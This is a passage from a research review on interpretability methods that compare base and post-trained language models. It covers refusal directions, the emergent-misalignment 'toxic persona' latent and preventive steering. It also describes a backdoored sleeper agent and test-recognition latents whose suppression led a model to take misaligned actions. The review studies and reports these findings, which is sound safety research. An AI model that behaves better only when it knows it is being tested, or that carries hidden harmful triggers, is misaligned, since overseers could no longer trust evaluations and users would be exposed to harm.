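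One of the refusal groups had a ratio of about 0.2. Its chat-only activity occurred in conversations when the assistant declined a request, and its base-only activity occurred on web text when people declined requests or refused to answer questions. Another refusal group was active on similar conversations, but its base-only activity was on legal and medical disclaimers. This suggests that the assistant's refusals combine at least two habits of human writing that the base model already represented.

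In the groups the researchers examined, whenever the chat-only strength was active on some tokens, the shared strength was active on more, so they found no completely new latent. The penalty makes this less surprising, because a heavier weight on b and c favors putting loosely related concepts into the same group. The researchers tried only one weight and suspect that a lower one might reveal new latents.

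They also proposed that the triggers change because fine-tuning alters which concepts occur together. On the web, people answer some dangerous questions and decline many harmless ones, while in a chat model's training data, harm and refusal occur together much more reliably.

To test this, they used existing SAEs for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B. They listed the latents that were more active on 84 prompts likely to lead to "I cannot" than on 84 likely to lead to "Yes", and separately listed those more active on 250 harmful prompts than on 250 harmless ones. The number of latents on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, was 0.19 in the base model and 0.39 in the chat model. If the two lists are equally long, they share about a third of their latents in the base model and more than half in the chat model.

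The change from 0.19 to 0.39 is suggestive, but each model had its own SAE, and two SAEs can divide up the same concepts differently, so some of the change could come from the SAEs rather than the models.

A toy experiment shows more directly that a change in correlation is enough to create exclusive latents. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on 1,000 texts that stop just before the word "blue" and 1,000 that stop just before "green". They trained one copy to predict the correct colours and the other to predict the wrong colour for half of the texts. Neither copy had to learn a new colour, but blue and green became closely linked in the second.

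An ordinary crosscoder trained on the two copies still produced a latent exclusive to each. Both latents promoted the words "blue" and "green", and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Anyone who looked only at the norms would have concluded that each model had a concept the other lacked.

It's less clear how far this result applies to the 134 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The toy experiment counted a latent as exclusive if its relative norm was above 0.7 or below 0.3, a much looser standard than 0.9 and 0.1. The search for close pairs also found none among the 134, so they are not copies of single base latents, though each could still be a mixture of several.

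### Refusal built from a base model's dictionary

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B could be a mixture of latents from the base model. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on the base model only, and computed the chat model's refusal direction as the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then tried to rebuild that direction from the SAE's latents.

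They chose the 64 latents whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. The positive combination of their directions closest to the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.51 with it. When they chose 64 latents in the same way from the base model's activity, the closest combination had a cosine of only 0.34, and just five latents were in both sets. Harmful instructions therefore activate mostly different latents in the two models, although the dictionary comes from the base model.

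The rebuilt direction also controlled the chat model's behaviour. When the researchers removed it from the activations, the share of safe answers to harmful instructions fell from 100 percent to about 10, as low as when they removed the real refusal direction. Removing the direction built from the comparison set left about 70 percent of the answers safe. Adding the rebuilt direction made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, while adding the comparison direction almost never caused a refusal.

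This is the best evidence so far that refusal depends on directions the base model already had, with new triggers, because the dictionary was trained without any chat model data. The cosine of 0.51 isn't due to chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach no more than about 0.17. But it accounts for only 26 percent of the refusal direction's squared length. The other 74 percent could come from other base latents or from something that post-training created.

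The two models also received prompts in different formats. Galichin and colleagues took the chat model's activations at the last template token and the base model's at a line break after the instruction. Some of the difference between the two sets of latents could come from this difference in position rather than from a change in how the model treats harmful requests.

The latents were chosen from the chat model, so testing whether the base model could use them to refuse requires adding a chat direction to the base model. The researchers who found the role-play latent did this for one token. Where the chat model began to refuse an inappropriate translation, the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. Adding one diff-SAE latent made it predict "you", as the chat model did, with a probability of 0.9. The base model's later layers could evidently use that direction, but the researchers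 had picked both the token and the latent for their large effect. Nobody in these studies repeated the test across the 134 chat-only latents, which would be the most direct way to sort them.

Jiralerspong and Bricken use a version of this test to compare chat models from different developers. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and use it to translate a latent's direction. They then steer both models and use a third model to rate how similar the effects are. A base model and its chat model largely share a coordinate system, so the same procedure might not need the map.

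### A model that is half base and half chat

Each of these dictionaries describes only one layer. The follow-up post also reports an experiment on the whole network, which replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with those of the chat model, a few at a time. The behaviour changed gradually. With half of the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but still answered more directly, like the base model.

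The hybrids' answers about their identity changed less gradually. When the researchers asked who had trained them, the early hybrids answered that they were ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. The hybrids called themselves Gemma, trained by Google, only once the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25 of 26.

The researchers think this happens because the chat model's early layers represent that the speaker is a chatbot, and the base model's later layers turn this into the chatbot most familiar from the web. If so, post-training only had to connect the chat format to the concept of an AI assistant that the base model already had, and then replace the name that came with it.

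The evidence is a brief description without counts, and a network made from two models could behave strangely for other reasons. But it suggests that the crosscoder may contain no latent for Gemma's specific identity. The 134 chat-only latents come from layer 13, in the middle of the network, and that identity may take effect only from about layer 20.

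## When fine-tuning changes a model's character, does it use directions already there?

When outsiders compare a base model with its chat model, they rarely know exactly what training came between the two. In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers choose the training data and can record the activations before and after. *Fine-tuning* here means a short extra round of training, often on a few thousand examples, and the model being fine-tuned is usually already a chat model.

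The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), 20 percent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6 percent on a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The persona selection model would predict this, because supplying flawed code for a lesson isn't evidence of bad character the way secretly putting a flaw in someone's program is.

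### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried other kinds of bad data. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned, but the correct sets did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user needs money quickly, and the model trained on bad car advice suggests robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme.

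Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded incorrect answers. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so scores alone seem unlikely to teach a model to be a villain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may have used a representation the model already had.

To look for that representation, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using only pretraining text. They then ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen across nine misaligned models. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, then tried a range of steering strengths for the 40 that caused the most misalignment. From these they chose the ten with the most control over misalignment, allowing no more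 than 10 percent of answers to be incoherent.

The strongest of the ten is the *toxic persona* latent. In web text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include wartime German airmen laughing about their attacks on English towns and a fan-fiction villain plotting a forced marriage. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks that give the model an unscrupulous character, and less active on other jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret it as a character rather than a single trait.

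Adding the latent's direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, the steered model asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI, the misalignment almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, so other directions must also contribute to it.

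Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm or satire. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a satire latent caused factual errors. Training on obviously wrong answers strengthened the sarcasm latents, while training on subtly wrong ones strengthened a latent for understatement. The fine-tuned models therefore seem to draw on a mixture of voices that depends on the training data.

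The toxic persona latent also became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

### Why bad advice strengthens a villain

Wang and colleagues also steered the original model with the toxic persona latent and measured its loss on the training data. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. So the latent helped predict bad advice before fine-tuning, and training could lower the loss just by making the latent more active. Because the latent also affects answers on other subjects, the change spreads beyond the training topic.

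Fine-tuning also weakened directions linked to the assistant. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activity fell most. Restoring the latent with the largest drop brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model, with less than 1 percent of answers incoherent. On web documents, this latent responds to instructions and explanations. In the chat model, it is the most active latent on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

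This finding matters beyond emergent misalignment because the SAE learned its directions from the base model. At least part of the chat model's assistant persona uses a direction that the base model used for explanatory writing, and that direction now has an additional trigger. This links the assistant to pretraining more specifically than the broad similarity of the Assistant Axis in base and chat models does.

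Directions already in the base model therefore have a large effect on the fine-tuned models' behaviour, but an SAE trained on the base model can't show whether fine-tuning also added new ones. The misalignment that remained after steering could come from either old or new directions.

Smaller models give similar results. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* partly replicated the work in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found latents for villains and gaslighting. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with one latent at a time and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

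However, text about bad behaviour isn't enough to cause the effect. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the structure of the answers or the phrasing of model-written text is also important. Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written data, including insecure code from public repositories and wrong answers to maths problems, barely activated the toxic persona latent. The misalignment this data caused in the safety-trained GPT-4o appeared only alongside incoherent answers. It's therefore uncertain how often ordinary bad data would trigger the same mechanism.

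### Predicting a change of character

Chen and colleagues used their persona vectors to track the effects of fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built some training sets to make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Other sets contained only mistakes in a narrow subject, but training on one of these, a set of wrong answers to maths problems, unexpectedly produced all three traits.

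For each fine-tuned model, they measured how far the average activation had moved along a persona vector v:

shift = (mean activation after − mean activation before) · v/‖v‖

The shift along the vectors correlated strongly with how much of the trait the fine-tuned model showed. The vectors came from the models before fine-tuning, so the new behaviour was largely predictable from shifts along directions that already existed. But the correlation doesn't establish that the shift caused the behaviour, and a new direction could have developed alongside it.

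Researchers can also predict the change from the training data before training. For each example, the *projection difference* is the projection of the training answer minus the projection of the answer the model would have written itself. Subtracting the model's own projection matters because some prompts produce a high projection even without training. Suppose a user asks for a villain's speech, and the training answer projects at 3.0 and the model's own answer at 2.8. The difference is only 0.2, so the model has little to learn from this example. A cruel answer to a cooking question might project at only 1.5, but if the model's own answer would project at −1.0, the difference is 2.5.

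Anthropic reports that the method also worked on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Models trained on the examples with the highest projection differences showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, and those trained on the lowest typically showed less. This held even after another language model removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining examples were not obviously harmful. For instance, requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

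### How adding the unwanted vector can protect a model

Subtracting a persona vector after fine-tuning can make a model less capable, so Chen and colleagues also tried *preventive steering*, which adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. A model trained on bad data while steered towards evil ended up less evil than one trained without steering.

Anthropic compares this to a vaccine, but a small calculation explains it better. Suppose that p is the projection the weights produce by themselves, s is the amount added by steering, and the loss on some malicious training data is

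L = ½(p + s − 5)²

The original model has p = 1. Without steering, the slope of the loss is 1 − 5 = −4, so training changes the weights until p reaches 5. With steering at s = 4, the activations already fit the data, so the slope is zero from the start and training doesn't change the weights. When the steering stops, p is still 1.

By the same reasoning, steering away from the trait during training should make it stronger afterward. With s = −2, training has to raise p to 7 to fit the data, so once the steering stops, the model shows more of the trait than it would after ordinary fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found this pattern in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. When they fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, about 24 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Steering it away from the misaligned persona during training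 raised this to about 50 percent, while steering along random directions of the same size did not increase it.

Preventive steering caused little or no loss on MMLU. In a preliminary check, Chen and colleagues also steered towards evil while training on correct medical advice, where there was no bad trait to prevent. The steered model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 72.4 before fine-tuning and 68.8 after fine-tuning without steering. Errors on the medical task fell from 12 to 4 percent with or without steering.

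The calculation assumes that the weights can fit the data only by moving along one direction, but a real network can use others. Nadaf notes that when Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a persona vector instead of steering, the model learned the same trait through other directions. Preventive steering may work better than a penalty because it removes the training pressure to learn the trait, rather than only discouraging movement along one direction.

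### Different lessons, similar directions

If fine-tuning draws on a persona the model already has, different kinds of bad data should move the model in the same direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team took one misaligned model and subtracted its mean activations on aligned answers from its mean activations on misaligned ones. Adding this difference to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and removing that direction from many other misaligned models made them more aligned.

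Nadaf compared three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. Their changes in activation scored 0.90 on a measure of how closely they shared one direction, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights.

The models may share specific components. Each layer's attention consists of several *heads* that work separately. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three subjects and looked for the heads that did most to move each model in its misaligned direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Three random lists of five from the 368 heads they ranked would almost never share even one.

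When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model, misalignment fell from 51 to 13 percent for finance, 42 to 11 percent for sports and 39 to 23 percent for medicine. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect. However, all three misaligned directions were computed from the same set of answers, written by the medical model. This may have made the models look more alike than they are.

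Nadaf's main experiment tests more directly whether the directions exist before fine-tuning, because Nadaf extracted them from the original model. The model was given identical answers after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference for each of four subjects. The directions overlapped heavily between subjects, with a score of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

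Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45 percent of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, whereas removing random ones left it at 27.5 percent. But removing the extracted directions also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so the intervention might have removed its ability to represent any bad character. The directions also came from a chat model, so post-training could have created them. Nadaf says the most valuable remaining measurement is to repeat the extraction on a base model.

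### What Delta-Crosscoder recovers

Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. To find them, *Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March 2026, reserves 80 percent of its latents for differences between the models and adds a loss that only those latents can reduce:

loss_Δ = ‖(h_after − h_before) − Σⱼ fⱼ (d_after,j − d_before,j)‖²

Here j indexes the reserved latents. The crosscoder also trains on answers written by each model, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to see.

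The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models, including six with emergent misalignment and others that had learned false facts or a secret word. For each model, they examined the three reserved latents most specific to the fine-tuned version. Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that controlled or clearly reflected the new behaviour in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents did so in six, and two BatchTopK versions did so in no more than five. When applied to two identical copies of a model, Delta-Crosscoder gave every reserved latent almost the same norm in both, so it doesn't seem to find differences where none exist.

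In the misaligned models, one latent controlled misalignment and another controlled refusal. Adding the misalignment latent to the original model also made it misaligned, which suggests that the original model could already use that latent's direction.

However, the false facts show why this test of steering isn't decisive. One model had learned from invented documents that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for a cake. The original model's answers contradicted this claim, but supported it when the model was steered with the relevant latent. The original model can't have had a representation of that invented fact. More likely, the latent pushed it towards baking and high temperatures, which it already represented. Steering can therefore work with a new direction that combines existing representations, and the misalignment latent could be one of these.

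### When the villain does not appear

How researchers train a model can affect whether it adopts a misaligned persona. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. One method updated all the weights, while the other used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 correction has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

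After low-rank training, 3.4 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning, which also moved the activations slightly away from the misaligned persona. Drake and Eberstadt argue that the persona is a shortcut, because a low-rank update can lower the loss by strengthening a direction that already exists, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the coding habit itself. Full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment, so the result depends on both the data and the method.

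The role of intent is also less clear in smaller models than in GPT-4o. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned. When the code was framed as educational, the rate was 4.5 to 8.0 percent, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found.

Even when misalignment appears, the model doesn't always behave like one consistent character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while identifying as aligned AI systems. The latter may have taken on the character of a deceptive villain, or they may have learned harmful habits without changing their self-concept.

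*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. After training on insecure code, models gave answers that clustered near the top of the rating scale and differed markedly from the original models' answers when playing a toxic character. The two sets of answers should have been similar if fine-tuning had simply turned the models into a toxic character. Fine-tuning on secure code did much less damage. Some of the apparent change of character in the models trained on insecure code may be a loss of control over characters in general.

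### From narrow fine-tuning to full post-training

Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that ordinary post-training does not. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. This average alone often revealed the training topic. When they added it to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

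An AI agent that could see these differences and ask each model up to five questions identified the general purpose of the training in 91 percent of cases. Without seeing the differences, the best agent succeeded in 39 percent, even with 50 questions. Training a base model into a chat model left little or no such trace.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, the model can lower its loss by representing finance even on unrelated text. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, although some models then learned the intended false facts less well. Minder and colleagues warn that models with such artificially strong traces may poorly represent the effects of full post-training.

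There is a strong objection to using emergent misalignment as a model of how the assistant forms. A dataset in which every answer is bad advice is the easiest case for selecting an existing direction, because a constant push along that direction lowers the loss on every example. But a constant push can't teach a model to refuse one request and answer a similar one, or to be brief with one user and thorough with another, as post-training must. The model must at least learn new triggers for existing directions, and the much longer training also gives it more opportunity to form new ones.

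Some evidence that fine-tuning selects existing directions also comes from outside these artificial datasets. Persona vectors extracted before training predicted how examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of varied, real conversations, would change a model. But Chen and colleagues chose those examples for their extreme projections, which made a shift along the vectors more likely. An unselected mixture of chats would be a fairer test, especially with checkpoints saved throughout training to show whether changes along the old directions continue to explain the model's behaviour.

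## Do the stages of post-training leave different marks, and are the marks larger than chance?

Ordinary post-training has several stages that use different kinds of data, but most comparisons of a base model with its chat model treat them as a single change. OLMo-3 7B is useful here because its developers published the model after each stage: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct.

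### Where trait vectors lose their effect

Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered all three versions with the trait vectors they had taken from base checkpoints. SFT weakened only the impoliteness vectors. The evil and sycophancy vectors weakened at the DPO stage, and RLVR reduced their effect only slightly further. They suggest that SFT's example answers are polite, which directly contradicts impoliteness, while DPO introduces preferences against harmful content.

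These results show how strongly each version reacts to a push, which can change even if its default behaviour doesn't. For example, a chat model that is almost never malicious could become harder to push towards malice without its users noticing.

The comparison between the base model and the SFT version is also harder to interpret than the later ones, because the base model continued texts about Alex while the later versions answered in chat format. This change in format might be why the evil vectors seemed to work better after SFT. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the increase to easier extraction from instruction-tuned models, but in this test every vector came from a base checkpoint. The format stayed the same from SFT to DPO, so it can't explain the drop at DPO.

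An older finding may help explain that drop. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues as showing that DPO makes a model less toxic by bypassing the directions responsible for toxicity, without removing them. If DPO did the same to OLMo-3, the evil direction would still be there, and a strong enough push along it would still work, as it does in the finished chat model.

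But DPO doesn't always make a model safer. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied Dolci, an open preference dataset released with OLMo-3. Training on it made a model less robust to jailbreaks than it had been after SFT and led to sycophantic responses. This can be compatible with the OLMo-3 result, since a model might flatter users more by default and still respond less to a sycophancy vector.

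In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues altered 5 percent of the SFT examples and 5 percent of the preference pairs to teach a trait, such as overconfidence or conflict avoidance. This was enough to produce each trait they tried. They altered the SFT data as well because the model didn't initially show some of the traits, and preference training is very unlikely to teach a trait that almost never appears in a model's answers. SFT is therefore the stage most likely to introduce a trait that the model lacks.

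### One crosscoder for three models

OLMo-3 went through its stages in sequence, so the effect of each stage depends on those before it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, instead trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B separately on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy of each model learned by SFT to imitate correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The other learned by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the final answer.

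Both methods raised the smaller model's score on MATH500, a mathematics test, from 26 percent to 68 with SFT and 77 with reinforcement learning. On SciQ, a set of elementary science questions, SFT lowered the score from 78.5 to 51.8 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.5.

To compare the models' activations, Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all three at once. Two separate crosscoders, each comparing one trained copy with the base model, couldn't show whether a latent that is new in the SFT copy is also present in the other copy. In the joint crosscoder, each latent has one activation strength and three directions, and its attribution to model m is

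share(m) = ‖d_m‖₁ / (‖d_base‖₁ + ‖d_SFT‖₁ + ‖d_RL‖₁)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a direction's entries. A latent that all three models use equally has a share of one third in each. If the three sums are 0.2, 1.6 and 0.2, the SFT copy's share is 0.8.

Most latents were shared. A substantial number belonged mainly to the SFT copy, and far fewer to the copy trained by reinforcement learning. The pairwise crosscoders showed the same pattern, and also showed that SFT dropped some of the base model's latents. Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT adds many specialised features, while reinforcement learning mostly reweights existing ones.

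This contrast may be overstated, for three reasons. The learning rate for SFT was 50 times as high as for reinforcement learning, so some of the difference may come from larger updates. The crosscoder's L1 penalty can also make latents falsely appear exclusive to one model, and a copy that has moved further from the base would have more of these. Half of the crosscoder's training text was reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which probably resembles the SFT copy's training data more than it resembles the other copy's own answers. That would make the SFT copy's latents easier to find.

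The latents also developed differently over time. Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints from each training run and listed the 50 latents most specific to each checkpoint. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from early on, while consecutive reinforcement learning lists shared almost no latents until near the end. They interpret this low overlap as a prolonged search for useful features, but they used a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint. If reinforcement learning created hardly any specific latents, small differences between the crosscoders could determine which 50 made each list.

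Shi and colleagues then looked for latents behind the improvement on other subjects. They used questions that the base model got wrong and the copy trained by reinforcement learning got right. They found 50 latents in the smaller model and 16 in the larger that became more active across all five question sets. Switching these latents off in the trained copy made it miss 14 to 46 percent of the questions. Strengthening them in the base model let it answer 12.5 to 56 percent correctly, which the researchers take as a sign that it already had the necessary knowledge.

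But the base models had answered all of these questions wrongly, so any change to their answers could only raise their scores. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, the two base models reached 36 and 12.5 percent, and random guessing would get 25 percent. On PIQA, which has two options and wasn't used to choose the latents, they gained 28 and 33 percentage points, and guessing would have gained 50. The latents may still matter, but these gains are weak evidence of that without the same test on random latents.

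### Following features during training

Developers can also compare snapshots from within a single training run. In one method for doing so, researchers continue training an existing SAE instead of building a new dictionary. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start with an SAE of about 256,000 latents trained on the model before fine-tuning. They then adapt it to the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning data along two paths:

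- new data first, then the new model
- the new model first, then the new data

Each latent keeps the same number throughout, so researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step. A latent that turns sharply in the second step of both paths has changed in response to both the new model and the new data.

They tested this on a sleeper agent that repeats a hateful sentence when a tag is present. For 169 latents, the cosine between the old and new directions fell below 0.7 in both second steps. Claude classified 12 percent of these as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. Steering with one of the 169 made the model write the sentence without the tag.

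Bricken and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, so that only the data changed. Claude judged 17 percent of the selected latents to be related, more than for the real sleeper agent. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the hidden behaviour. The method therefore finds the right latents but also many wrong ones, and you can't tell them apart by their labels alone. Bricken and colleagues add that all the directions could drift during fine-tuning without any change in what the model computes.

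Anthropic has compared snapshots in this way before releasing models. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers trained a single SAE on one post-training snapshot, checked that it also worked on others, and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. Activations barely changed on pretraining-style documents but changed a lot on everyday chat questions, mostly in latents for the chat format.

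The most notable changes came on tests that tempt the model to misbehave, where latents for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text became more active. This suggests that the model had become better at recognising tests. To test whether this affected behaviour, the researchers steered against 14 directions related to such recognition, one at a time, on 100 test prompts. The model took no misaligned actions without steering. Steering against the most effective directions raised the rate to 8 to 9 percent, while steering with ten random latents of the same length left it at zero. Some of the model's good behaviour on these tests therefore seems to depend on recognising them as tests.

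The latents that became less active are more relevant to character. One responds to mystical-sounding, often harmful AI personas that resemble the voice Lu and colleagues produced by steering models away from the assistant. Another responds to an AI reflecting on itself, and its activity fell the most when the researchers asked the model for its opinions. So post-training may suppress some alternative characters as well as strengthen the assistant.

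Later system cards contain similar comparisons. In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reports that a latent for storytelling became more active on several misalignment tests, while latents for harmful requests became less active. Early in post-training, a latent that promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful" became substantially more active, including on part of the sentence where the model introduces itself as Claude. Latents for evaluation awareness did not become substantially more active in the reinforcement learning transcripts that the researchers monitored. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had, with only modest effects on its behaviour.

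In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the final model with its base model as both read the same openings. Emotion vectors were mostly about as active in both, but persona vectors for rigour, such as "cautious" and "analytical", were more active in the final model. Steering an earlier version of the chat model with these vectors made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. This looks like a shift of the default position along existing directions, the simplest case of selection. However, projecting a base model's activations onto a vector doesn't show that the base model uses that direction the way the final model does.

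The same investigation found that steering with a given latent often had different effects at different points in post-training. It also found no clear relationship between a latent's effect on misaligned actions and how much its activity had changed. This is a problem for any comparison that tracks a latent's activity and assumes its role stays the same.

### How far apart are two runs of the same training?

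All of these comparisons use one training run per model or method. Repeating a run with a different random seed might remove some of the differences from the base model and introduce others. In October 2026, Chen, Le and colleagues measured how much of a typical difference could come from the random seed.

They compared models using a *co-activation graph*, which records which latents at one layer tend to be active together with which latents at a later layer. They ran 500 passages of general text through Qwen3-1.7B and applied SAEs trained on the base model to layers 14 and 22, at the last token of each passage. The connection from latent i to latent j has the weight

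w(i, j) = average over passages of zᵢ · zⱼ

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the latents' activation strengths at the two layers. For each passage, only the 2,000 largest products count. The graph consists of the 10,000 connections, or edges, with the largest weights.

The *edge-Jaccard distance* between two graphs A and B is

D = 1 − (edges in both A and B) / (edges in A or B)

If two graphs share 9,700 of their 10,000 edges, there are 10,300 different edges in total, and D = 1 − 9,700/10,300, or 0.058.

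That is about the distance between the base model and a copy after 29 steps of SFT. Two SFT runs that differed only in seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half that distance. The *rerun band* is the range of distances between runs of the same training. Chen, Le and colleagues count a trained model as outside the band if it is further from the base than any two of these runs are from each other.

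| Training | Between reruns | From the base | Models outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
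| GRPO, 100–300 steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

The SFT result is clear in both models. In Qwen3-1.7B, each SFT run replaced about 300 of the base graph's 10,000 edges, while two runs differed from each other by only about 185, so roughly 70 percent of the changes in one run also occurred in another. For DPO, the figure is only a little over half. The expected figure would be half if the base model were just another run, because all the models would then be equally far apart.

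DPO lies at the edge of its band and does not move steadily outwards with more training. In an earlier version of the analysis, 0, 2 and 4 of the four models fell outside the band at 12, 29 and 60 steps, which looked like an effect of longer training. The researchers withdrew that interpretation because they had built the base graph on a different type of GPU from most of the others, and changing the GPU alone can move a graph by about as much as changing the seed.

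The GRPO models were no further from the base than from one another, even though their accuracy at writing software function calls rose by 36 percentage points on 100 held-out problems. (SFT's gain of 11 points was too small to distinguish from zero.) A result inside the band therefore means only that this measurement couldn't detect a change. Chen, Le and colleagues also point out that they measured accuracy on function calls but built the graphs from general text, so the graphs may have missed task-specific changes.

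### How much a few reruns can prove

The average distance between the SFT runs and the base is about 18 standard deviations above the mean distance between reruns. Four runs are too few to infer a probability of error as small as that figure would suggest.

Suppose SFT changes the graph no more than a change of seed does. The base is then interchangeable with the k trained runs, which gives k + 1 equivalent models. One of them counts as the odd one out if it is further from each of the others than any two of the others are from each other. Two models can't both meet this condition. If a and c both did, then for any third model g, a would have to be further from g than c is, and c further from g than a is. At most one of the k + 1 models can be the odd one out, and each is equally likely to be, so the chance that it is the base is at most

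p = 1/(k + 1)

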